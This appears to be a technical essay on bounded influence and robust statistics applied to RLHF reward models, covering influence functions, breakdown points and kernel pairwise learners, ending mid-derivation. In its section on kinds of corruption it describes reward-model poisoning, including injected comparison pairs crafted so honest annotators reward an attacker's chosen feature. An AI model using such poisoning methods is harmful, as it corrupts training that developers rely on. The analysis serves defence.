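# Bounded influence in preference learning: how far a few corrupted comparisons can move a reward model

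## Preference data, reward models and the measures of robustness

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores for better ones. Developers fit it to human judgements, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data are comparisons, each a judgement that response a is better than response b for a given prompt.

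Some comparisons are wrong, because the annotator (the person or model who supplies them) may misread a response, hurry, or lie. Whether a few wrong comparisons can do much damage is a question about robustness. By the early 1970s statisticians had precise terms for such questions, which typically involved a list of measurements with a few wild values. One of these terms, "bounded influence", means that a single data point can change an estimate only up to a fixed limit, however extreme the point is. Applying the idea to reward models takes some care, because a comparison is a more unusual kind of data point than a measurement.

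### From comparisons to scores

For each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a scoring model to take the place of a human annotator. The responses can be curated, generated by snapshots of a model from different points in training, or freshly sampled from a pre-trained model, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the same method to a different family of generative models. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and split it into pairs. Either way, each record in the data set holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

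*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these records as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, on which reasonable people may differ. They are not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is, and an annotator may also reward a confident answer that is false.

To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of response a to the prompt in question. Then

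P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance, so at a gap of 2 the lower-scoring response still wins about one comparison in eight. These upsets are ordinary noise, and a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model accounts for them. A comparison is corrupted when its label or its pair of responses does not come from the assumed process.

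The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Any sensible measure of how far a reward model has moved must therefore use these differences rather than the scores themselves.

The fitting step chooses r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record in which a beat b contributes the logistic loss

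−log σ(r(a) − r(b)) = log(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

and the learner minimises the average over the data set, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is just logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the model does not commit anyone to the view that human values are really a single number. In practice r is a large neural network, a transformer with one extra output that reads off a score at the last token of the response.

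Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, a and b, and 75 prefer a. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability that a is preferred matches the observed share, so the fitted reward gap is log(75/25), or about 1.10. With many prompts and only one or two judgements on each, the network has to share information between pairs, and it is much harder to trace how a wrong judgement affects the fitted rewards.

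Once the reward model is trained, developers hold it fixed and adjust the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. At the optimum, the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(y)/β), so an error of size δ in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds between them by e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about seven. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so this figure is only indicative, but it shows why a modest error in the reward may change the language model substantially. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, puts the same formula into the logistic loss, so the comparisons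 train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

### The influence function

The standard description of bad data comes from Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). Huber supposed that the data follow a mixture, (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the normal distribution the statistician assumes, H is an unknown contaminating distribution, and ε is the contamination fraction. An observation comes from Φ with probability 1 − ε and can be anything with probability ε.

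Frank Hampel, in doctoral work of 1968, put all the contamination on one point and let its share shrink to nothing. Let P be the distribution of the data, T(P) the estimate that a method would produce from it, and δ_z the distribution that puts all its weight on the point z. The influence function is

IF(z) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)] / ε.

The influence function IF(z) measures how fast the estimate moves per unit of contamination at z. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. An estimator has bounded influence when IF(z) stays below some fixed limit for every z.

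For instance, Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reanalyses measurements from 1905 on two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normally distributed data. From largest to smallest, the ten differences between the drugs are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0, the first well above the rest.

The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Most of the difference comes from the largest value. Without it, the mean falls to 1.24.

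The mixture with a point at z has mean (1 − ε)μ + εz, where μ is the old mean. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives the mean's influence function, z − μ, which grows without limit as z moves away from μ. If someone misplaces a decimal point and types 46 for 4.6, the mean of the ten numbers rises to 5.72. Typing 460 raises it to 47.12. The median remains 1.30 in both cases.

For the median, suppose P has median m and density f(m) there, and put the contamination at some z above m. The new median is the point with a share 1/(2(1 − ε)), or roughly 1/2 + ε/2, of the good data below it. The median must move right by about ε/(2f(m)) to take in the extra ε/2. So the influence is 1/(2f(m)) for any z above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for any z below it, however far away z is. In the sleep data, an eleventh value of any size leaves the median at 1.3, because the fifth and sixth values are both 1.3.

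A bounded influence can still be large. If there are few data points near the median, f(m) is close to zero and the limit is high. For example, if a population is split into two camps with few people in between, a modest amount of corruption can move the median from one camp towards the other.

Huber's paper also gives a way to tell which estimators have bounded influence. Both the mean and the median minimise a sum Σ ρ(x_i − T), with ρ(t) = t² for the mean and ρ(t) = |t| for the median. Hampel notes that the influence function of such an estimator is a multiple of the slope of ρ. The slope of t² grows without bound, while that of |t| is always 1 or −1. Huber's proposal is quadratic near the centre and linear beyond a cut-off k, so it behaves like the mean on good data and like the median on outliers. The logistic loss has a slope between −1 and 0. This gives some reason to hope for bounded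 influence in reward models but does not guarantee it, because a reward model depends on everything in the two responses and the slope of the loss is only one factor in how the model changes.

### Maximum bias, breakdown point and qualitative robustness

The influence function describes vanishingly small contamination. Real data sets have more than that: Hampel collected figures from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values were the rule. For a definite contamination fraction the relevant quantity is the maximum bias,

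b(ε) = the largest value of |T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)| over all distributions Q.

A simple counterpart for the ten sleep values is to replace some of them with whatever numbers shift the estimate most, and measure how far it moves. The table includes the 10% trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and the highest of the ten values and averages the rest. It is 1.40 before any values are replaced.

| Values replaced | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the 10% trimmed mean | Largest shift of the median |
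|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | no limit | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 10 | no limit | no limit | 0.30 |
| 3 of 10 | no limit | no limit | 0.80 |
| 4 of 10 | no limit | no limit | 2.20 |
| 5 of 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In the median column, the shift grows faster than the number of bad values. One bad value shifts the median by 0.05, so linear extrapolation would give 0.20 for four. The true figure is eleven times as large, because the good values are sparser away from the centre and each further replacement moves the median across a wider gap. An influence function cannot show this because it gives only the initial slope. It does show which points affect the estimate most, information that is lost in the maximum bias, which takes the worst case over all points.

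The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contamination that can make an estimate useless. It first appears in print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because any positive fraction of bad data can make it useless. The breakdown point is 10% for the 10% trimmed mean and 50% for the median. Both of these estimators have bounded influence functions, but their breakdown points show that the median tolerates more contamination.

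No reasonable estimator of location has a breakdown point above one half. The lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) show this with an equal mixture of a population and an exact copy of it shifted far to the right. Since either half could be the contamination, an estimator that stayed close to the original would also have to stay close to the copy, which is impossible when the two are far apart.

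An estimator with a high breakdown point can still give a poor estimate. Four bad values can move the median to 3.5, above nine of the ten original numbers, without breaking it down. A reward model can also be worthless even when its scores stay finite, for example if it gives every response the same score.

Qualitative robustness concerns the distribution of an estimate over repeated samples, and its definition uses the Prokhorov distance between distributions. Two distributions are within ε of each other if we can turn one into the other by moving a share of at most ε of the probability any distance and the rest by no more than ε. An estimator is qualitatively robust if, for any tolerance, there is an ε, the same for every sample size, such that data distributions within ε of each other give distributions of the estimate within that tolerance. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*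 (Hable and Christmann, 2009) explains that such an estimator tolerates small errors in many observations and large errors in a few.

The small errors are new here. Rounding the sleep data to whole numbers introduces a small error in every value, and it moves the mean from 1.58 to 1.50 and the median from 1.30 to 1.00. In this sample, rounding affects the median more than the mean, even though the median is the safest of the three estimators against gross errors. A maximum bias that counts only replaced values does not measure this effect.

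The requirement about sample sizes also matters, because an estimator can pass a check at one small sample size and still fail at scale. If one measurement in a million comes out as a billion, the error almost never appears in samples of ten, and the mean looks stable. In samples of ten million, the error appears about ten times and adds roughly 1,000 to the mean. Hable and Christmann prove that something similar can happen when a learner weakens its penalty on complexity as the data grow, even if it is robust with the penalty held fixed. Qualitative robustness is a yes-or-no property and doesn't measure how far an estimator moves, so two estimators that have it may differ greatly in this respect.

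### Three kinds of corruption

Huber's mixture allows the bad data to follow any distribution. With preference data, it helps to specify what has gone wrong, because the possible damage depends on how much of the record an error affects or an attacker controls.

The mildest case is a flipped label on a genuine pair, where the prompt and both responses are intact and only the verdict is reversed. The cause might be a slip, a misunderstood instruction or deliberate sabotage. If the model's reward gap between the responses is 2, the flip raises the loss on that record from 0.13 to 2.13, and in general the increase equals the gap. In the example with 100 annotators, flipping five of the 75 votes for response a lowers the fitted gap from 1.10 to log(70/30), about 0.85. A flip cannot introduce anything extreme that was not already in the data, just as changing the sign of an entry in the sleep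 data would not change its size.

An attacker who injects a pair chooses the prompt, both responses and the label. The influence function describes this case, with z free to take any value. The attack can work even if the label is honest. To make the reward model favour some odd feature, an attacker can write two responses that differ enormously in that feature and little else, and make the one that has it slightly better, so that a conscientious annotator prefers it. Protection against flipped labels therefore does not guarantee protection against injected pairs.

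Corruption can also affect all of one annotator's comparisons. If 50 annotators supply 200 comparisons each, one bad annotator accounts for 2% of the data. That looks like a small ε, but those 200 errors share a cause and may all push the reward model in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Hampel mentions a similar case in the classical setting, a two-way table in which one row behaves differently from the others. There too, the number of bad entries is a poor guide to the harm, because the error affects the row as a whole.

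Honest disagreement is harder to classify. An annotator who sincerely prefers short answers in a pool that prefers long ones has corrupted nothing, yet the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has the same score for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling such judgements produces a single score that depends on the loss and on how the developer sampled the comparisons, rather than a neutral human preference. Annotators who see this may have an incentive to misreport. So under the definition used here, whether a comparison counts as corrupted depends partly on the learner's assumptions.

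### Items and comparisons

Much of the theory on learning from pairs concerns a different sampling scheme from the one behind reward models. Christmann and Zhou (2015), in *On the Robustness of Regularized Pairwise Learning Methods Based on Kernels*, who prove bounded influence for a class of such methods, begin with n items, each with its own label: documents with relevance grades, say. The learner forms the pairs itself, and chooses the function f that minimises

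(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j L_ij(f) + λ‖f‖².

Here L_ij(f) is the loss on the pair of items i and j, which depends on the two items, their labels and the scores that f gives them. The regularisation strength λ sets the weight of a penalty on the size of f. The double sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, including each item paired with itself. Such an average is called a V-statistic; without the self-pairs, it is a U-statistic. Work on robust statistics considered pairs from early on, and the summary of Huber's 1964 paper ends with estimators that minimise a sum over pairs of observations.

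One bad item corrupts every pair that includes it. If the pairs are arranged in an n-by-n grid, the item fills one row and one column, which is 2n − 1 of the n² cells, or about 2/n of the total. With 1,000 items, that is 1,999 of a million pairs. For the U-statistic, the share is exactly 2/n.

The same doubling appears with larger fractions. If a share ε of the items is bad, a random pair is clean with probability (1 − ε)², so 5% bad items appear in 9.75% of the pairs and 10% appear in 19%. At about 29% bad items, only half the pairs are clean. This matters for the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of observations. It gives 1.32 on the sleep data, close to the ordinary median. A median breaks down only when half of its inputs are bad, but the inputs here are pairs, so the estimator breaks down at about 29% bad observations.

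The developer of a reward model samples n comparisons and the fit averages over them, so one bad comparison has a weight of 1/n. This is closer in form to ordinary regression, with a pair of responses as the input, than to the double sum of Christmann and Zhou, where one bad item enters many pairs. The labels also differ. Grades on individual items put all the items in one consistent order, so a wrong grade misplaces an item relative to many others. Annotators who judge pairs can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and a wrong verdict affects only one pair.

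Rankings fall in between. If an annotator ranks four responses and the developer splits the ranking into its six pairs, a response that the annotator misread appears in three of them. That half is the same 2/n fraction as for the pairwise learner, with n = 4, but here it occurs in a data set that otherwise looks like a list of separate comparisons. Anyone who counts the six records as independent judgements will underestimate how much one mistake can contribute.

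## Why kernel pairwise learners have bounded influence

In a kernel pairwise learner, the slope of the loss and the size of an item's features limit how hard a bad item can pull on the learned function, while the penalty λ‖f‖² pulls the function back towards zero. If the slope and feature size are bounded and λ stays above zero, the influence of any single item is bounded. Christmann and Zhou proved theorems based on this idea, and Gensler and Christmann (2020) extended them to a wider class of learners in *On the robustness of kernel-based pairwise learning*.

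### Kernels, features and the penalised risk

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel has a feature map Φ that turns each input into a vector, often with infinitely many coordinates, and k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The learner fits a function f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, which is linear in these features but can be a very flexible function of x.

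The length of Φ(x) is √k(x, x). We write ‖k‖ for the largest such length over all inputs. For the Gaussian kernel it is 1, because every input has similarity 1 to itself. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖k‖‖f‖, so a limit on how far f can move in this norm also limits how far any score can move.

The influence function concerns a distribution P of items rather than a finite sample, so the learner's objective becomes

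J_P(f) = E_PP[L(f)] + λ‖f‖²,

where E_PP is the average over pairs of items drawn independently from P. Its minimiser is f_P.

In Christmann and Zhou's setting, f scores one item at a time. Gensler and Christmann let f take two inputs and assign a value to the pair. Such an f(x, x′) need not be a difference of two scores, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The difference of scores is a special case, with pair features Φ(x, x′) = Φ(x) − Φ(x′). The derivations below use the two-input notation because it is shorter, and ‖k‖ now stands for the greatest length of a pair's feature vector. For score differences with a Gaussian kernel, the squared length is 2 − 2k(x, x′), so ‖k‖ is at most √2.

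### The assumptions

Both papers assume that the loss is convex in the prediction, with continuous and bounded first and second derivatives. |L|₁ denotes the steepest slope the loss can have. The kernel must be bounded and continuous, and λ must be a fixed positive number. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, a condition that data from a pool of annotators may not meet. The distribution is otherwise unrestricted, so the outcomes may have infinite variance or no mean.

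Christmann and Zhou's main example is the logistic pairwise loss. Let u = (y − y′) − (f(x) − f(x′)) be the error in the predicted difference between two outcomes. The loss is

ρ(u) = u − 2a log(2σ(u/a)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and a > 0 is a tuning value. The curve looks like a parabola near zero and runs parallel to |u| further out. Its slope stays between −1 and 1, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/(2a).

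Squared loss, whose slope is 2u, and exponential loss do not qualify because their slopes are unbounded. The hinge loss, which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, has a bounded slope but no derivative at the kink. The kink matters less because Gensler and Christmann's bound on the bias holds for any convex loss with bounded slope. Only the influence function needs the second derivative. Christmann and Zhou's proof also requires the second derivative to vary smoothly with the prediction, at a rate that does not depend on the items, although the theorem does not list this assumption. The logistic pairwise loss satisfies it.

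### Shifted losses

If outcomes follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, the average of |y − y′| is infinite. The average loss is then infinite for every f, so minimising it cannot single out an f. This is a problem for a theory of contamination, which has to cover every distribution the bad data might follow.

Both papers use a device that Huber introduced for other estimators in 1967. They subtract from each loss its value at the zero function:

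L*(f) = L(f) − L(0).

Suppose two outcomes differ by a million and f predicts a difference of 2. The absolute loss is then 999,998, and the shifted loss is −2. However extreme the outcomes, the shifted loss on a pair is at most |L|₁ |f(x, x′)| in absolute value. A bounded kernel guarantees that f is bounded, so the average shifted loss is finite.

The subtracted term does not depend on f, so the minimiser stays the same wherever the original problem had one. On a finite data set the original problem always has one, so fitting the model never requires the shift. The shift is needed only for the theorems, where it ensures that f_P is defined for every P. Shifting does not work for squared loss, because L(f) − L(0) still contains the product of the outcome difference and the prediction, and the average of that product may not exist.

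### The representer theorem

At the minimum of J_P the gradient is zero. Write h_P for the slope of the loss on a pair, evaluated at f_P. Then 2λf_P + E_PP[h_P Φ] = 0, or

f_P = −(1/(2λ)) E_PP[h_P Φ].

The representer theorem expresses the learned function as an average of pair features, each weighted by the slope of the loss on that pair. Pairs that the function fits well contribute little because their slope is near zero, and no pair contributes a vector longer than |L|₁‖k‖, however badly the function fits it. It follows that ‖f_P‖ ≤ |L|₁‖k‖/(2λ) for every distribution P.

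The second half of the theorem compares the fits under two distributions, P and Q. By convexity, the loss at f_Q on any pair is at least the loss at f_P plus h_P times the change in prediction. Averaging this over pairs from Q and adding the penalties gives

J_Q(f_Q) ≥ J_Q(f_P) + ⟨f_Q − f_P, E_QQ[h_P Φ] + 2λf_P⟩ + λ‖f_Q − f_P‖².

Since f_Q minimises J_Q, the left side is no larger than J_Q(f_P). Substituting −E_PP[h_P Φ] for 2λf_P and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality leaves

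‖f_P − f_Q‖ ≤ (1/λ) ‖E_PP[h_P Φ] − E_QQ[h_P Φ]‖.

Most of the robustness results follow from this representer inequality. The right side contains the slopes h_P from the fit to P but nothing from the fit to Q. We can therefore bound the change in the learned function without refitting the model, using only the change in the average of one fixed, bounded quantity when Q replaces P.

### The influence function

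Let f_ε be the fit to the contaminated distribution P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εδ_z. It satisfies the zero-gradient condition

2λf_ε + E[h Φ] = 0,

with the average taken over pairs from P_ε and the slopes h evaluated at f_ε. As ε grows from zero, the average changes because the data change, and f_ε has to move to restore the balance. Christmann and Zhou differentiate this condition with the implicit function theorem and obtain

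IF(z) = −M(P)⁻¹ T(δ_z; P).

T is the rate at which contamination at z disturbs the gradient while f stays fixed:

T = E_Pz[h_P Φ] + E_zP[h_P Φ] − 2E_PP[h_P Φ].

E_Pz averages over pairs whose first item comes from P and whose second is z, and E_zP averages over the same pairs in the opposite order. Each average in T has length at most |L|₁‖k‖, and the last average in T counts twice, so ‖T‖ ≤ 4|L|₁‖k‖.

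M describes how strongly the objective resists a move. It is the second derivative of J_P, a linear operator that plays the part of a matrix in infinitely many dimensions. For any direction g,

⟨Mg, g⟩ = 2λ‖g‖² + E_PP[h′_P g(x, x′)²],

where h′_P is the second derivative of the loss. Convexity makes h′_P non-negative, so M is at least 2λ times the identity, and its inverse can stretch a vector by at most 1/(2λ). Together the two limits give

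‖IF(z)‖ ≤ 2|L|₁‖k‖/λ for every item z.

A small example illustrates both parts. Half the items are of type A with outcome 1, and half are of type B with outcome 0. The types are so dissimilar that k(A, B) is practically zero. The loss depends only on the gap d = f(A) − f(B). For a given d, the penalty is smallest when f(A) = d/2 and f(B) = −d/2, where it equals λd²/2. Half of all pairs mix the two types, so the learner minimises ½ρ(1 − d) + λd²/2. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a = 1, and 1% of the data are bad items of type A with some other outcome.

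| Outcome of the bad items | Fitted gap, squared loss | Fitted gap, logistic pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| no bad items | 0.909 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.738 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 0.738 |
| 1,000,000 | 18,003 | 0.738 |

Under the logistic pairwise loss, the damage stops growing almost at once as bad outcomes get larger. For very large bad outcomes, T in the formula has length 1.21. In the direction that changes the gap, M equals 0.69, with 0.20 from the penalty and 0.49 from the curvature of the loss on clean pairs. Dividing the length of T by M gives a shift in f of 1.76 per unit of contamination, and the gap moves √2 times as far, or 2.49. For 1% of bad items, the formula therefore predicts that the gap moves by 0.025, which matches the table.

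The general bound allows the gap to move by 0.4, or 16 times as much. The bound ignores the curvature, which in this example is the main limit on the gap's movement, and it assumes that every pair has the longest possible features and the steepest possible loss slope.

### A linear bound on the bias, and its constants

For a definite share of contamination, Gensler and Christmann state that

‖f_P − f_(P_ε)‖ ≤ (8/λ) ‖k‖ |L|₁ ε,

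where the bad items may now follow any distribution. The representer inequality yields a smaller constant. By the earlier count of pairs, a pair drawn from P_ε contains at least one bad item with probability 2ε − ε². Only those pairs can change the average of h_P Φ. Replacing a vector of length at most |L|₁‖k‖ by another changes it by at most 2|L|₁‖k‖, so the average changes by at most 2(2ε − ε²)|L|₁‖k‖, which is below 4ε|L|₁‖k‖. Dividing by λ gives 4/λ in place of 8/λ.

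The inequality itself has slack as well. Its proof uses only the fact that J_Q is no higher at f_Q than at f_P. Because of the penalty, however, J_Q rises by at least λ‖f − f_Q‖² as f moves away from f_Q. Including that rise replaces 1/λ by 1/(2λ), and the bound becomes

‖f_P − f_(P_ε)‖ ≤ (2ε − ε²) ‖k‖ |L|₁ / λ.

For small ε the constant is 2/λ, which matches the bound on the influence function. In the example, with 1% bad items, the gap can move by at most 1.6 under the published bound, 0.8 with the constant of 4, and 0.4 under the sharpest version. The published result is correct but loose by a factor of about four.

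Christmann and Zhou prove a similar inequality for any two distributions P and Q, bounding ‖f_P − f_Q‖ by 4c‖k‖²/λ, where c limits the slope of the loss in each of its two scores and ‖k‖ refers to single items. Their derivation gives ‖k‖ to the first power. The square belongs in the corresponding bound on scores, since a score can change by up to ‖k‖ times the change in f. The slip makes no difference with a Gaussian kernel, where ‖k‖ is 1, but the derivation does not support the printed version for a kernel with ‖k‖ below 1. The factor 4 can also be reduced to 2, because the representer theorem limits the norm of each function to c‖k‖/λ. Christmann and Zhou's bound on the scores, |L|₁‖k‖²/λ, is correct as stated. Their proof gives twice that figure, but the representer theorem removes the extra factor of 2.

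These limits hold even when all the data are bad, so the learner never breaks down in the classical sense of going to infinity. But the limits can be too loose to protect the ranking. In the example, the limit on any change in the gap is 20, while the true gap is only 1. Bad items of type A with very negative outcomes pull the fitted gap down to zero once they make up about 19% of the data. Above that share, the learner ranks B above A, even though its scores remain finite and modest.

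### What fails without each assumption

The table shows that influence can be unbounded when squared loss is combined with unbounded outcomes. The influence on the gap is 2(y₀ − 1)/(1 + λ), where y₀ is the outcome of the bad items, so it grows without limit as y₀ increases. If the outcomes are grades from 0 to 4, the slope of the loss at the fitted function is at most twice the sum of 4 and the largest predicted difference. Because the slope is bounded, the formula for the influence function gives a finite bound, although the theorem as stated does not cover this case.

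A loss with a bounded slope is not enough to bound influence if the features can grow. Suppose the kernel is linear, k(x, x′) = xx′ on the real line, so that f(x) = wx. Half the items sit at x = 1 and half at x = −1, and each outcome equals x. With the logistic pairwise loss, a = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the fitted w is about 1. If 1% of the items instead sit at x = 1,000 with outcome 0, the fitted w drops to about 0.001. An outcome of 0 is ordinary here, and the loss has a slope of at most 1, but each bad pair contributes a gradient of about 1,000 to w because the slope multiplies the feature.

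Hable and Christmann study support vector machines, the counterpart of these learners for single items. They note that the Gaussian kernel is always bounded, while non-constant polynomial kernels and the exponential kernel are bounded only if the inputs are. Clipping or rescaling the inputs to a fixed range therefore restores the guarantee for a linear kernel, but the bound grows with the range.

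The penalty matters most where clean data are scarce. Suppose the bad items are of a new type C, different from A and B, with a very large outcome. A share 2ε(1 − ε) of all pairs joins a C to a clean item, and each of these pairs pulls f(C) upwards with a slope of 1. The penalty pulls back with a force of 2λf(C), so the two balance at f(C) = ε(1 − ε)/λ. With 1% of bad items, this is 0.099 at λ = 0.1, 9.9 at λ = 0.001 and 990 at λ = 0.00001, provided the bad outcome is larger than these values. This simple attack reaches about a third of what the sharpest version of the bounds allows, so their 1/λ factor is not an artefact of the proof.

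By contrast, the influence of contamination among the type A items on the gap rises only from 2.5 to 4 as λ falls to zero, because the clean pairs supply curvature of their own. A small λ is therefore fairly safe where clean data is plentiful but dangerous elsewhere, and a single worst-case constant doesn't show this difference.

### A bounded loss that is not convex

A loss that levels off might seem safer than one that keeps rising. Christmann and Zhou consider the minimum-error-entropy loss,

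ρ(u) = 1 − exp(−u²/(2h²)),

which comes from information theory, where the aim is to concentrate the errors as tightly as possible. The scale h is a tuning value. With h = 1, an error of 3 costs 0.989 and an error of 1,000 costs 1, so a wild outcome costs hardly more than a moderately bad one.

For any loss between 0 and c, they prove that contamination changes the minimum of the penalised risk by at most 2cε(1 + ε). For a fixed f, contamination can change the average loss only through the pairs that contain a bad item, and the loss on each can change by at most c. If no function's risk changes by more than a given amount, neither does the lowest risk. Counting pairs as before tightens the limit slightly, to c(2ε − ε²). With 1% bad items, the minimum of the minimum-error-entropy objective changes by less than 0.02.

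But this result concerns the value of the objective, and a user needs the function. The loss is not convex, so several functions may share the lowest risk. Suppose h = 1, λ = 0.001, type B items have outcome 0, and type A items split into two groups with outcomes 5 and −5. The objective then has two local minima, with gaps of about 5 and about −5, and the one that matches the larger group is lower. If the group with outcome 5 grows from 49.5% to 50.5% of the type A items, the best gap jumps from about −5 to about 5, although by symmetry the minimum risk is exactly the same before and after.

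Under the logistic pairwise loss with a = 1, the same change moves the gap gradually from about −0.6 to 0.6. This is still a large effect for so few items, similar to the effect of a sparse middle on the median. Christmann and Zhou leave the influence function of the minimiser open for non-convex losses because the minimiser may not be unique. A bounded loss can therefore keep the risk stable, but without convexity the learner's predictions can still reverse.

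### Qualitative robustness

Christmann and Zhou prove qualitative robustness in two steps, and Gensler and Christmann follow the same route for functions of two inputs.

We first show that the map from P to f_P is continuous. Let distributions P₁, P₂, … converge weakly to P, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. The corresponding distributions of pairs then converge weakly too. Since the kernel and the slope of the loss are continuous and bounded, h_P Φ is a bounded continuous vector-valued function of the pair, and its averages also converge. By the representer inequality, the distance between the fit to P_n and the fit to P is at most 1/λ times a quantity that goes to zero.

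A bounded kernel limits the damage from gross errors. Continuity protects against rounding errors. Without it, a tiny change in an input could make its features jump, and tiny errors in all the items could add up to a large change in f. The bound on the bias doesn't require continuity because it depends only on how many items are bad, not on how far each one has moved.

The second step uses Cuevas's 1988 theorem, a version of Hampel's result for estimates that are functions rather than numbers. An estimator is qualitatively robust if, at every sample size, it applies the same continuous map to the sample's empirical distribution. Roughly, in large samples the empirical distribution is close to the true one, so continuity of the map keeps the estimate close to what the true distribution would give. For small samples, continuity in the individual data points is enough. The kernel learner qualifies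 because, for any n, it fits n items by applying the map from P to f_P to the distribution that gives each item weight 1/n.

Christmann and Zhou prove a similar result for the bootstrap, in which an analyst draws many new samples from the data with replacement, refits the learner on each, and uses the spread of the fits to measure uncertainty. Contaminated data could distort this spread even if it barely changed the original fit. They show that the bootstrap distribution is also qualitatively robust, but their proof requires the space of items to be compact. For inputs and outcomes that are real numbers, this means that they must lie in a closed and bounded set. Compactness guarantees that the map from P to f_P is uniformly continuous, which the proof needs. The bootstrap result therefore doesn't apply to data with unbounded outcomes, although the result for the original fit does.

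### The conflict with consistency

All of these guarantees assume a fixed λ. Statisticians usually also want a learner to be universally consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the data grow, whatever the distribution. A fixed penalty generally prevents this because it keeps pulling f towards zero even when the data are unlimited. Gensler and Christmann prove consistency, for kernels rich enough to approximate any function, when λ_n shrinks to zero slowly enough that λ_n² n goes to infinity. Hable and Christmann remark that every proof of universal consistency they know of for support vector machines relies on a shrinking penalty, which destroys the qualitative robustness of these machines. Gensler and Christmann note that the same conflict applies to pairwise learners.

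The example with type C shows why. Let P contain only types A and B, and let Q be the same except for a share ε of type C items with outcome 1,000. Under Q, a consistent learner must eventually score C about 1,000 above B, however small ε is, because that is the correct difference. Under P, the learner never sees a C, and the penalty leaves f(C) at zero. So as n grows, the two fits end up about 1,000 apart although the distributions differ by only ε. Qualitative robustness would require the fits to stay close at every sample size. A learner cannot both eventually fit the rare C items as real data and resist them forever as contamination, and it cannot tell from the data which they are.

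The faster λ_n shrinks, the sooner the conflict matters. With λ_n = n^(−1/4), the penalty is 0.1 at 10,000 items and 0.01 at 100 million, so 1% of bad items raises f(C) to about 0.1 at the smaller size and 1 at the larger. With λ_n = n^(−0.4), which also satisfies the condition for consistency, f(C) rises to about 0.4 and 16. At realistic sample sizes, a slow schedule may therefore sacrifice fairly little robustness.

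Analysts often choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. Corrupted comparisons in the held-out data can then affect the fit by changing which λ is chosen. The theorems don't cover this effect because they apply only to the fit at a given λ.

A weaker property, finite-sample qualitative robustness, is compatible with a shrinking penalty. Its simplest definition fixes the sample size first and lets the tolerated contamination depend on that size. Support vector machines can have this property, and in 2015 Christmann and Zhou listed the pairwise version as an open problem. But their main theorem seems to imply it under the simplest definition, because λ_n is a fixed positive number at any given sample size, so the result for fixed λ applies.

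By the sharpest bound on the bias, replacing m of n items changes f by at most 2m‖k‖|L|₁/(nλ_n). Suppose ‖k‖ and |L|₁ are both 1, λ_n = n^(−1/4), and an analyst wants to keep the change below 0.1. The tolerated share of bad items is then 0.5% at 10,000 items and 0.05% at 100 million. This share shrinks towards zero, which is why the uniform guarantee fails, but the tolerated number of bad items grows from 50 to 50,000. An attacker who can corrupt only a fixed number of items therefore has less influence as the data set grows, whereas a constant error rate, such as 1% of careless entries, eventually exceeds the tolerated share, whatever limit the analyst sets on the change.

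## What one comparison does to a Bradley-Terry fit

A bad comparison adds only one term to the average loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model, and its effect on the fit is the product of three factors that we can calculate. One factor depends on the label and never exceeds 1 in size. Another is the difference between the features of the two responses, which has no limit unless the developer imposes one.

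### The influence formula

Suppose the reward is linear in some fixed features, r(a) = w·φ(a), where φ(a) is the feature vector of response a and w is the vector of weights the learner fits. For a comparison between responses a and b, the feature difference is x = φ(a) − φ(b), and the label y is 1 if the annotator preferred a and 0 if they preferred b. The model's probability that a wins is p = σ(w·x).

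The logistic loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. In both cases its gradient with respect to w is −(y − p)x. Its second derivative is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which does not depend on the label y.

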